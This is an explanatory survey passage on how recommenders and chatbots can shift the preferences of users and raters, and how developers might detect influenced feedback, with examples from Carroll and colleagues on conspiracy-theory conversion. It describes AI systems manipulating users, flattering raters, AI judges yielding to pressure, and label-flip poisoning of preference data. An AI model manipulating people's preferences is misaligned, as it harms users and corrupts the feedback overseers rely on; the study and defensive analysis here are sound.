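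The table shows scores for that kind of recommender, when training and scoring both used the true rules for how the simulated users changed.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current, after the recommendations | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural, after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

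Without the penalty, users came to engage with items that they would originally have been indifferent to. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced current engagement by about 30%. The increase in the total from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that total.

The penalty also leaves some incentive to change people. A third of the objective still rewards engagement under whatever preferences the recommender has produced, whereas the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues does not reward such changes. Making the recommender short-sighted does not solve the problem either. One that maximised only immediate engagement, without a penalty, shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, and its total was 9.69.

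A real company would not know the true rules, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training inside their learned model of users, then scored the recommenders with the true rules. The penalty still worked, raising the total from 3.36 to 15.52.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating the recommenders. It rated the penalised recommender at 15.15, which is nearly right, but the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice its true total. It still ranked the two correctly, but a developer who used it to decide whether a shift was serious enough to act on would have underestimated the worst case.

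The training logs were also unusually helpful. In half of the sessions, the recommender showed the random baseline's mix of items 80% of the time. In the rest, it chose at random among selections that mostly featured one type of content. A company's logs come mainly from recommenders tuned for engagement, so its model would have to extrapolate much further to estimate preferences under the random baseline. Even with these logs, estimates of what a user's preferences would have been under random recommendations were somewhat less accurate than ordinary predictions of the next preference.

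### Tests on real users

Experiments on real users since 2025 have tested parts of this approach, but the evidence for the penalty itself still comes from simulation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) shows that one part can work at scale. Its model covers two million Netflix users in the US and about 7,000 titles, and condenses each person's viewing history into a current preference state. The researchers used randomised recommendations to help estimate the model and check its predictions of how viewers substitute one title for another. But the study measures what people watch, so it doesn't show how far the recommendations changed their tastes.

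*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tried the random baseline in a much larger experiment. An Indian video and social media platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for two million users, while six million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, the random feed cut the time people spent on the platform by 35%. In a follow-up survey, the users who had previously seen the most hateful content, and whose feeds changed most, reported spending more time on other platforms. With the random feed, users who had previously seen the least of this content saw about 13 toxic posts instead of 10.

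A random recommender is not the same as no recommender. It shows some people unwelcome material that their usual feed would have filtered out, and it leads others to switch to a competitor that has its own algorithm. People's preferences after a month of random recommendations reflect both effects.

For political attitudes, the choice of baseline may not matter much over such a short period. Kalra's survey found no difference between the two groups and was large enough to rule out a gap of even five percentage points. But users with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen it. Kalra explains this by saying that people's tastes stayed fixed and they sought out what the feed no longer supplied. If that is right, a learner that took sharing rates at face value would wrongly infer that random recommendations had made people like toxic posts more, when they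 had only made the posts scarcer.

### When the influence was useful

Like strict invariance, the counterfactual method discards good advice. If the supervisor recommended B because the tax rule had changed, a chatbot trained on the feedback raters would have given without the recommendation would give the outdated answer 84% of the time.

If the company knows which part of the influence was informative, it can fix this by choosing a default in which raters learn about the new rule but not about their supervisor's opinion.

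Changes of taste are harder to handle. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that the counterfactual and random baselines both ignore whether people welcome a change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually introduced this person to mushroom dishes might be doing what they wanted, but the penalty would still apply, because the new taste departs from both their initial and their natural preferences. A system that avoided the penalty could leave people with tastes they would rather lose.

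Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless recommendations. A developer could add more shifts to the list, but would first have to decide which changes are acceptable. Even a perfect forecast of natural change would not show that natural change deserves more authority than other kinds of change.

### People who were never untouched

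All these methods need some way to learn what people are like without the influence, and switching the influence off may not provide it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for those who already had the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect.

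Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. A developer who turned off the algorithm and treated the next month's feedback as the baseline would be measuring opinions that the algorithm had helped form.

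Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed. The remaining 24% can't simply stand in for an untouched population, because they had chosen their setting and may have differed from other users in the first place. (Such differences could also account for some of the asymmetry.)

A counterfactual therefore needs a date from which the influence is absent. A person's feedback if the recommender stopped today can differ from their feedback if they had never used it. Carroll and colleagues' backward estimates are meant for the second case, but they go back only to the first entry in one company's log, and someone who opens a new account may have already used similar services elsewhere for years.

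This difficulty already arises in studies of chatbots. In the 28-day experiment by Shi and colleagues, all three groups talked to ChatGPT, so comparing them cannot show what people would have preferred without it.

Without an unexposed group, researchers could give people different amounts of an influence and extrapolate down to zero, but the result can be wrong if the effects don't follow a straight line. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. A moderately relationship-seeking AI was the most appealing and produced the most attachment, so extrapolating from strong doses alone would give the wrong baseline.

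Over four weeks, people's desire to continue using the relationship-seeking AI also diverged from how much they enjoyed it. A preference-dynamics model trained on choices would mostly learn the desire to continue. Before estimating the uninfluenced preference, a developer would have to decide whether that preference means what people would have sought out or what they would have enjoyed.

For a new system, the most dependable source of counterfactual feedback is probably a small, randomly chosen group of users who get the default from their first day and stay on it. Their average feedback estimates the average that all users would have given under the default, without a model of how preferences change. But the group must stay representative, which is difficult if people leave because the default is as unappealing as Kalra's random feed.

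## How can influenced feedback be found in collected data?

Most existing datasets have no group of raters who received the default from their first day, so a developer who suspects that someone influenced the labels has to look for traces of that influence in the data or question the raters again. The simplest check would be to show raters their recorded choices and ask them to spot errors, but people are bad at this.

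In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu asked 50 people to make 20 choices each between two chatbot answers. After four of these choices, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the one the person had selected and asked for a reason. People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

People who fail to notice a swap may not have changed their minds. Wu had language models match people's reasons to the two answers, then checked the results by hand. In 69 cases, the reasons fitted the answer the person had chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. In 42 cases they fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to fit either. The page showed only one answer, so a platform that keeps both in view might catch more errors.

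AI judges can reread what they wrote, which should make a false record easier to spot. Wu tested fifteen of them on 200 pairs of answers, calmly telling each judge after its choice that it had preferred the other answer. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some relied on having written down their reasons. When the first reply contained only a choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

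Social pressure swayed AI judges far more than false records did. When Wu described a judge's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and the judge should reconsider, the median judge switched 91% of the time. (This median covers thirteen models, because a coding error affected the other two.) A developer who asks an AI judge to double-check a suspect label should therefore avoid hinting at the expected answer.

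### Why accuracy hides bad labels

Wu also studied how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, then measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers on unaltered test data. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved this gap in a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it in a model with 2 billion. But swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

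Accuracy doesn't reveal the damage because it depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A, which implies a score gap of 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are then swapped at random, the share choosing A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The gap shrinks by about half, to 1.05, but the model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair is unchanged.

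The lost signal matters when a system uses the scores to choose between many answers. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. When half of the training labels were swapped, a model trained on the original labels rated the picks no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

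Statistical tests can reveal the corruption. McNemar's test uses only the test pairs that exactly one of two models ranks correctly. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the clean one on about 970 of 8,552 test pairs (about 11%). The clean model was right on about 520 of these and the corrupted one on about 445, a difference of 75 that corresponds to a 0.9-point loss in accuracy. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 31, so this one is suspicious. The test detected 10% corruption in 64% of Wu's comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. A more sensitive test, which compares several training runs of each kind, detected every level of corruption.

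Both tests need a clean reference, here models trained on the unaltered labels, which a developer whose only dataset is suspect does not have. Even Wu's reference was clean only in the sense that nobody had deliberately swapped its labels, since participants in the human experiment agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56% of the time.

Swapped labels stand in for influence, but nobody was persuaded to give them. Random swaps can reverse a majority only if they affect more than half of the labels, whereas the supervisor in the tax example can reverse one by influencing a much smaller share. The company's test labels would probably also come from the same raters. In the even mix of neutral and briefed raters, 55% of labels favour B. The wrong model, which prefers B, would therefore score 55% on held-out labels, while one that had learned the neutral preference for A would score 45%.

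### A shielded group

The company can create a clean reference by randomly choosing some raters and keeping the supervisor away from them. To find out how many it needs, let p₁ be the share choosing A in the shielded group and p₂ the share in the other group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

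The number 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With shares of 60% and 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.09 = 39.25, so 40 raters per group are enough, though detecting a smaller difference would take far more.

| Who is influenced in the unshielded group | Share choosing A, shielded and unshielded | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears the supervisor | 60% and 30% | 40 |
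| Half hear the supervisor | 60% and 45% | about 170 |
| Something makes 2% of raters switch to B | 60% and 58% | about 9,500 |

The last row shows why a chatbot that manipulates only a few susceptible users can escape notice. The formula also assumes one label per rater. Ten labels from each of 40 people are less useful than one label from each of 400, because one person's labels tend to be similar.

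*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how large an influence such a comparison can reveal. In the study, 410 raters tagged the themes in quotes from community conversations, and a control group saw no AI suggestions. The control group's majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by only 40%. Among raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on the layout. The number of quotes tagged with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 of 200 to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a similar rise in overlap among expert annotators, from 43.9% to 71.5%.

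The influence would have been hard to spot without the control group. Raters who saw suggestions generally felt more confident, took no less time, and did not fail significantly more of the questions that checked whether they understood the task. Schroeder and colleagues note that GPT-4 would have looked much better if its developers had evaluated it against the labels it had helped produce.

However, a shielded group cannot reveal which individual labels changed or anything that influenced both groups. Researchers also have to set it up before collecting the labels, so it cannot help with an existing dataset.

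### Asking the same raters again

If the company can still reach its raters, it can repeat the comparison a few days later without the supervisor. Raters who only wanted to please the supervisor should go back to A. But people also contradict themselves when nobody has influenced them, so the company needs to know how often that happens.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. This rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently each time, would also repeat their choice in 68% of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

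A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of influence. Many answers changing in the same direction are stronger evidence. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies a rhetorical device in research papers, used hidden repeats to check for this pattern. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which suggests noise because the changes were nearly balanced. In the tax example, if the supervisor's influence has worn off, about 30 of every 100 briefed raters should switch from B back to A, with no matching movement the other way.

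Repeating the question misses any influence that lasts. It also can't distinguish a rater who was being polite from one whom the supervisor persuaded for a day. If the delay is short, raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to stay consistent.

Reversing the order of two answers exposes raters who tend to pick whichever is on the left, and rewording exposes those who react to phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version.

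They also audited PRISM, which contains exact repeats. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, presumably because it contained nothing to have a preference about. Most feedback datasets lack the repeated items needed for such an audit, but developers can add a few cheaply when collecting new data.

These tests detect unstable answers, but influence can make answers very stable. A rater who follows the supervisor will choose B whichever side it is on and however the company words the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out a similar gap, since raters who understand "helpful" differently from what the developer intended may apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

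### Comparing raters and dates

Agreement between raters, which developers often treat as a sign of quality, also increases when the raters share an influence. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and those on which all five human raters agreed rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. Comparing teachers is informative only if they have been exposed to different influences. The company might, for example, compare its own staff with raters from an outside firm, although the two groups could have different tastes to begin with.

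A change-point test looks for a point where a series of labels starts to behave differently. According to *TRACE* (2026), the standard methods monitor a system's error rate, which requires a continuous stream of correct answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) could track errors this way because its raters labelled images with known contents. Of 2,571 people, it found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. Two of the three drifting raters it studied closely had passed the attention checks.

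Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so a developer has to monitor how often people choose each kind of answer. Similarly, in the study of annoying phrases, one annotator marked 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, they also checked whether knowing the results could have primed the annotators, and found little sign of it.

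A jump like this shows when something changed, but not what. The questions, the raters or the model being rated may all have changed on the same day. Repeating a fixed set of comparisons throughout the project rules out a change in the questions, and keeping the same raters rules out a change in the raters. The test needs accurate dates and can't detect influence that was there from the start, so it would miss the supervisor in the original tax example, whose recommendations follow a coin toss throughout.

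### Estimating each rater's reliability

When there is no answer key and no shielded group, the learner can try to estimate the rewards and the raters' reliability together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability score a to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater chooses A) = σ(a(r_A − r_B)).

An ideal rater has a score of 1, one who answers at random has 0, and one who consistently reports the opposite preference has −1. The algorithm starts with a guess at the rewards, scores each rater by how well their choices fit those rewards, and then uses the scores to re-estimate the rewards. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. A rater with a negative score is still useful, because the model reverses their answers.

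The method was tested on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 people about which of two faces was older. Artificial raters were then added who answered at random, always picked one side or deliberately reversed their answers. Even when these made up 44% of all raters, methods that estimate rater reliability remained the most accurate, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model got much worse. Without artificial raters, estimating reliability raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The method is also less dependable when each rater supplies only a few labels.

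*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) found the same pattern after corrupting the labels of up to half of its annotators. As the number of corrupted annotators grew, reliability models beat a simple majority vote by a wider margin.

These experiments corrupted raters independently of what any supervisor wanted. The tax example shows how the method can fail when raters share an influence. Suppose each rater judges many similar pairs, and half the raters always hear the supervisor recommend the long answer, B. The neutral raters' choices imply a gap of +0.41, and the briefed raters' choices imply a gap of −0.85. Two explanations fit these data equally well.

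| True gap, r_A − r_B | Reliability of neutral raters | Reliability of briefed raters |
|---|---|---|
| +0.85 | 0.48 | −1 |
| −0.85 | −0.48 | 1 |

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that models of this kind have a global sign-reversal ambiguity, meaning that reversing every reward and every reliability score leaves the predictions unchanged. A natural way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that raters are reliable on average. Here that assumption selects the bottom row, because the briefed raters are more consistent. The bottom row treats the supervisor's view as the truth and the neutral raters as adversaries.

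FactorBT, an older model that Shejole and colleagues describe, handles known distractions better. It gives each rater a separate sensitivity to irrelevant features, such as an answer's position on the screen. The company could include the supervisor's recommendation as one of these features, but only if it had recorded which raters heard it.

### Malicious, mistaken and persuaded teachers

A label favouring B may come from someone trying to mislead the learner, someone who made a mistake or someone who now sincerely prefers B. The tests above cannot reliably distinguish these cases, which call for different responses.

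A malicious teacher deliberately reports something other than their real preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters may have an incentive to do this once they understand how a system combines their answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one rater who does this can, in the worst case, make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

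One remedy is to take the median of the raters' estimated preferences. Suppose five raters value brevity at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and median are both 3. If the last rater claims 50 instead, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a cautious version of this rule gives raters little to gain from lying and approaches the best result as the number of raters and the amount of data grow. Without such assumptions, any method that makes honesty each rater's best strategy achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. The median also does not protect against a supervisor who has swayed most of the raters.

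Instead of limiting what a dishonest rater can achieve, a developer can look for unusual behaviour. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) does this for public rankings of AI models. From past votes, it estimates the probability that an ordinary user would cast each vote x, and then calculates

T = −2 Σ ln P(x | ordinary user).

A high T means the user's votes are unlikely to have come from an ordinary user. The developer simulates many ordinary users and flags anyone whose T is higher than nearly all of theirs. This method needs past data that is free of manipulation. It may miss an attacker who votes normally most of the time, and it may flag an honest person with rare tastes.

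In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study how much damage a reversed label could do in direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They do not try to identify attackers. The loss from a single label has a slope of σ(d) − 1 if the label favours answer A and σ(d) if it favours answer B, where d is the gap the system currently assigns between the two. Reversing the label therefore changes the slope by exactly 1, whatever the system has learned. In the simplified models they analyse, the effect on the parameters depends only on how much the two answers' features differ.

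A developer can therefore rank all the pairs by potential damage before training starts. The developer sets an upper limit, K, on the number of reversed labels. One version of the method then removes the K pairs with the most potential damage, and the other gives them less weight. Neither version needs clean data, but the developer has to guess K. If every rater was honest, removing these pairs only distorts the result. Yang and colleagues found that removal helped most when an attacker had concentrated on the high-impact pairs, and that reducing the weights preserved more of the honest information.

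A mistaken teacher would give a different answer if they knew the facts. When the company repeats a question, inconsistent answers reveal careless mistakes but not a misconception that many raters share. A teacher whom the supervisor has persuaded is even harder to detect, because they will give the same answer next week and agree with everyone else who heard the same argument. They can pass every test for carelessness, yet be mistaken for part of a coordinated attack in a test for unusual voting. Telling these cases apart may require an intervention, such as correcting a false claim.

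### Tracing harm to individual labels

Other methods score labels instead of raters. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a reward model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. Labels that would increase those errors are suspect. In this paper, "influence" means a label's effect on the model, not anyone's effect on a rater.

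In their main experiment, they altered 6.6% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. If we pick one altered and one unaltered label at random, the method rates the altered one as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried achieved about 60%.

The method depends heavily on the trusted set. Min and colleagues looked for a bias towards long answers using trusted comparisons in which the better answer was concise. As few as 50 trusted examples worked well, but the 80% figure fell to 62% when they came from a different dataset. To find the supervisor's influence, the company would need a trusted set containing neutral choices on similar questions. It could choose suitable examples only if it already suspected the right influence.

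They then applied the method to HH-RLHF's original labels. People who reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged only 13 to be wrong. The method is a good way to decide which labels to check by hand, but automatically deleting everything it flags would remove many correct labels. Checking by hand can also reveal problems that have nothing to do with raters. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that was found by manual inspection months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

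### What to do with suspect labels

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 ways of cleaning preference data and separates finding unreliable labels from treating them. The choice of treatment can matter as much as the detection. Suppose 60 of the tax company's 100 neutral raters chose A, compared with 30 of its 100 briefed raters. Assume again that the recommendation pushed nobody towards A. Of the 70 briefed raters who chose B, 40 would have done so anyway and 30 switched.

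| Treatment | Labels for A and B afterwards | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 90 and 110 | 45% |
| Discard all briefed labels | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| Discard briefed labels that favour B | 90 and 40 | 69% |
| Discard only the 30 switched labels | 90 and 80 | 53% |
| Reverse only the 30 switched labels | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| Count briefed labels at half weight | 75 and 75 | 50% |
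| Ask briefed raters again, after the influence has worn off | 120 and 80 | 60% |

Even with a perfect detector, the company gets the wrong result if it discards only the influenced labels. The 30 people who switched all preferred A at the baseline, so deleting their labels removes 30 of A's supporters from the data. Discarding every label from briefed raters works because the coin toss made the briefed and unbriefed groups alike. The company should therefore select labels by raters' exposure rather than their answers.

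Discarding whole raters can also change the result for reasons unrelated to influence. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The filtered dataset is stricter, but it is still unknown whether a reward model trained on it would be better.

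Each treatment can also underrepresent people who sincerely changed their minds. Suppose ten of the 30 switchers had learned from the supervisor that the tax rule in answer A really had changed. Discarding the briefed labels removes their new view. Reversing the switched labels is worse, because it records the ten as supporting an answer they now know to be out of date. Half weight counts their new view half as much, and a reliability model may do much the same without anyone deciding that it should.

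How serious it is to drop raters' labels depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who apply the developer's own standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A developer can reasonably overrule raters hired to apply its guidelines, but dropping the labels of raters who represent the public is more like refusing to count their votes.

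Asking raters again is slower and more expensive, but it lets them speak for themselves. The ten who had learned about the rule would choose B again, and if the other 20 went back to A, the overall share choosing A would be 55%. The new request must be neutral, because raters may take a repeated question to mean their first answer was wrong. The company should also ask some raters whose labels it does not suspect. Otherwise, only people who disagreed with the expected answer would have to defend their answers twice.

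## Which preferences should count after they have been changed?

Even if the tax company could find every influenced label and knew what had caused it, it would still have to decide what to do about two raters who switched from the brief answer to the long one. The supervisor sent the first to the complaints desk for a week, where she read letters from customers who had lost money because an answer left out an exception. She came to care about details that used to bore her. The supervisor flattered the second rater until he adopted the supervisor's taste. Both raters now sincerely prefer answers with caveats, but neither would have at the baseline.

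A causal test gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show which change was better. Most people would probably say the first rater had learned something and the second had not. A learner that restored everyone's uninfluenced preferences would undo the effects of good teaching along with those of manipulation.

### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward from a fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they rate things, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule

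T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to a world in state s′ and a person in state θ′. Every version of the person can rate every action, including actions that affect a different version.

The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original state when the system stops showing them.

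| | Bob's rating before exposure | Bob's rating after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

No policy is best for Bob both before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, he wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes one, but afterward he wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops being one.

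Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with the "natural reward evolution", which is how the person's reward function would develop if the system always did nothing. Because the future is uncertain, this is a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. Bob would naturally stay as he is, so showing him conspiracy theories is influence.

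Many people would side with the original Bob. Diana's case has the same numbers and causal structure, yet many people would side with Diana as she is after the change. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

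No rule based only on the numbers and the causal structure can favour both the earlier Bob and the later Diana. More data of the same kind would not help, because the example already assumes that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change them. A critic could reply that the model leaves out something important, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that developers could include every morally relevant fact for a system that handles all kinds of situations. It is also debatable whether the trainer should nudge Diana, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

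### Eight objectives

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a problem for different rules. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it did, he would come to dislike the life of a poet and rate each step of it at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give such a system.

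| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the person's ratings of each step at the time | Converts Bob if the plan has at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person's ratings of all the steps at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step, because he will approve afterwards |
| Initial reward | The ratings that the person would have given all the steps at the start | Makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob converted if he starts that way |
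| Natural-shifts reward | The ratings the person would have given at each step if the system had done nothing | Makes Derek a poet, and gives no credit for improving on natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Rules out welcome changes, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current rating of the next step alone | Makes Derek a poet, and keeps a converted Bob converted |
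| Privileged reward | The ratings from one chosen reward function throughout | Requires someone to choose that function, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Unambiguous desirability | No single score; the policy must be at least as good as inaction under every reachable reward function | Often permits only inaction |

If several policies qualify under the last objective, the system must choose one that it cannot improve under one reward function without making it worse under another.

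With real-time reward, doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 for the first step and +100 for each later one. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more (20 versus 0), but over three, showing him the theories earns more (100 versus 30). Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement have a similar objective, since they count each click according to what the user likes at the time.

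Ordinary RLHF is closer to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Relying on the person's initial preferences seems safer, since the system gains nothing by changing the preferences it is judged by. But it may still have a reason to change the person. Derek initially wants to be a poet more than anything else, but becoming one makes him unhappy. A system that follows his initial preferences would still encourage him to become a poet and remain one. Path-specific objectives, which score plans as if preferences followed a default, can raise the same problem if they use Derek's present ambition as that default.

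Initial reward can also lock people into their current preferences. If a developer trains a reward model when Bob already believes the conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing them to him. If he stopped believing them, it would persuade him again.

With final reward, the best policy is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop. Presumably his old ambition then returns, so when he judges the result, he approves of all the poetry that made him miserable at the time.

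Unambiguous desirability avoids these outcomes by giving every version of the person a veto. The original Bob rates any exposure as worse than inaction, so the system leaves him alone. It leaves Diana on the couch for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes the test, developers should reconsider whether to build the system. But treating inaction as the safe option is a moral choice. The test requires unanimous consent only for departures from inaction, even though Diana's energised self would suffer from inaction.

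Mathematically, a single reward function can depend on the person's cognitive state if the description of the world includes that state. But if the converted Bob and the original Bob rate the same action differently, someone still has to decide which rating goes into the function.

### Why changing the planning horizon does not remove influence

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up rewards. A shorter horizon rules out some influence, because a system that plans two steps ahead cannot carry out a plan that takes ten steps. It also removes the incentive for influence that earns reward only after many steps, such as converting Bob, who objects at first.

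But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now, and the user loses trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose the headline, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Flattery can also be rewarded immediately.

Longer horizons can also create new incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that the system cannot reverse. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could otherwise, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile under real-time reward. A company that lengthened the horizon to discourage misleading headlines might therefore give its recommender an incentive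 to make users addicted.

In one of their examples, the system has a reason to influence the person only at intermediate horizons. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, 9 in the third, and one less in each step after that. The system cannot switch courses once it has begun.

| Steps in the plan | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence |
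|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

In one example, influence is the better plan only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. In another, influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. Real cases are unlikely to be this neat, but a developer who tests a few horizons and finds no influence cannot assume that the horizons in between are safe.

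### Wanting what is available

Philosophers have long debated similar questions about poverty, upbringing and brainwashing. Elster (1983) named *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, because it no longer wants them. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the criterion of justice when what people want may depend on what they can get. He calls wants formed this way adaptive preferences.

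A recommender could change users' preferences without persuading anyone. Suppose a video service stops offering documentaries because they are expensive, and its users gradually lose interest in them. A learner that measures what users want now would rate the service as harmless.

The main objection to Elster's view is that adapting to circumstances is often sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and comes to love it has not lost her freedom. A defender can reply that she changed her tastes deliberately, knowing why, whereas the fox does not realise that failing to reach the grapes changed its opinion of them. But this reply makes awareness the test, so the preferences of someone who has knowingly resigned herself to an unjust situation would also count.

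The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worries about women who have grown up with deprivation and accept it as normal. She argues that a society should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as being able to live in good health, whether or not people ask for them. Critics usually object that this is paternalistic. Nussbaum replies that a capability is an opportunity, not an obligation, so someone with enough food can still choose to fast. An AI system could follow this approach by keeping options available to people who have stopped asking for them. Its developers would still have to decide which options to protect, and would face the same difficulty as with privileged reward.

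### Accepting how a preference was formed

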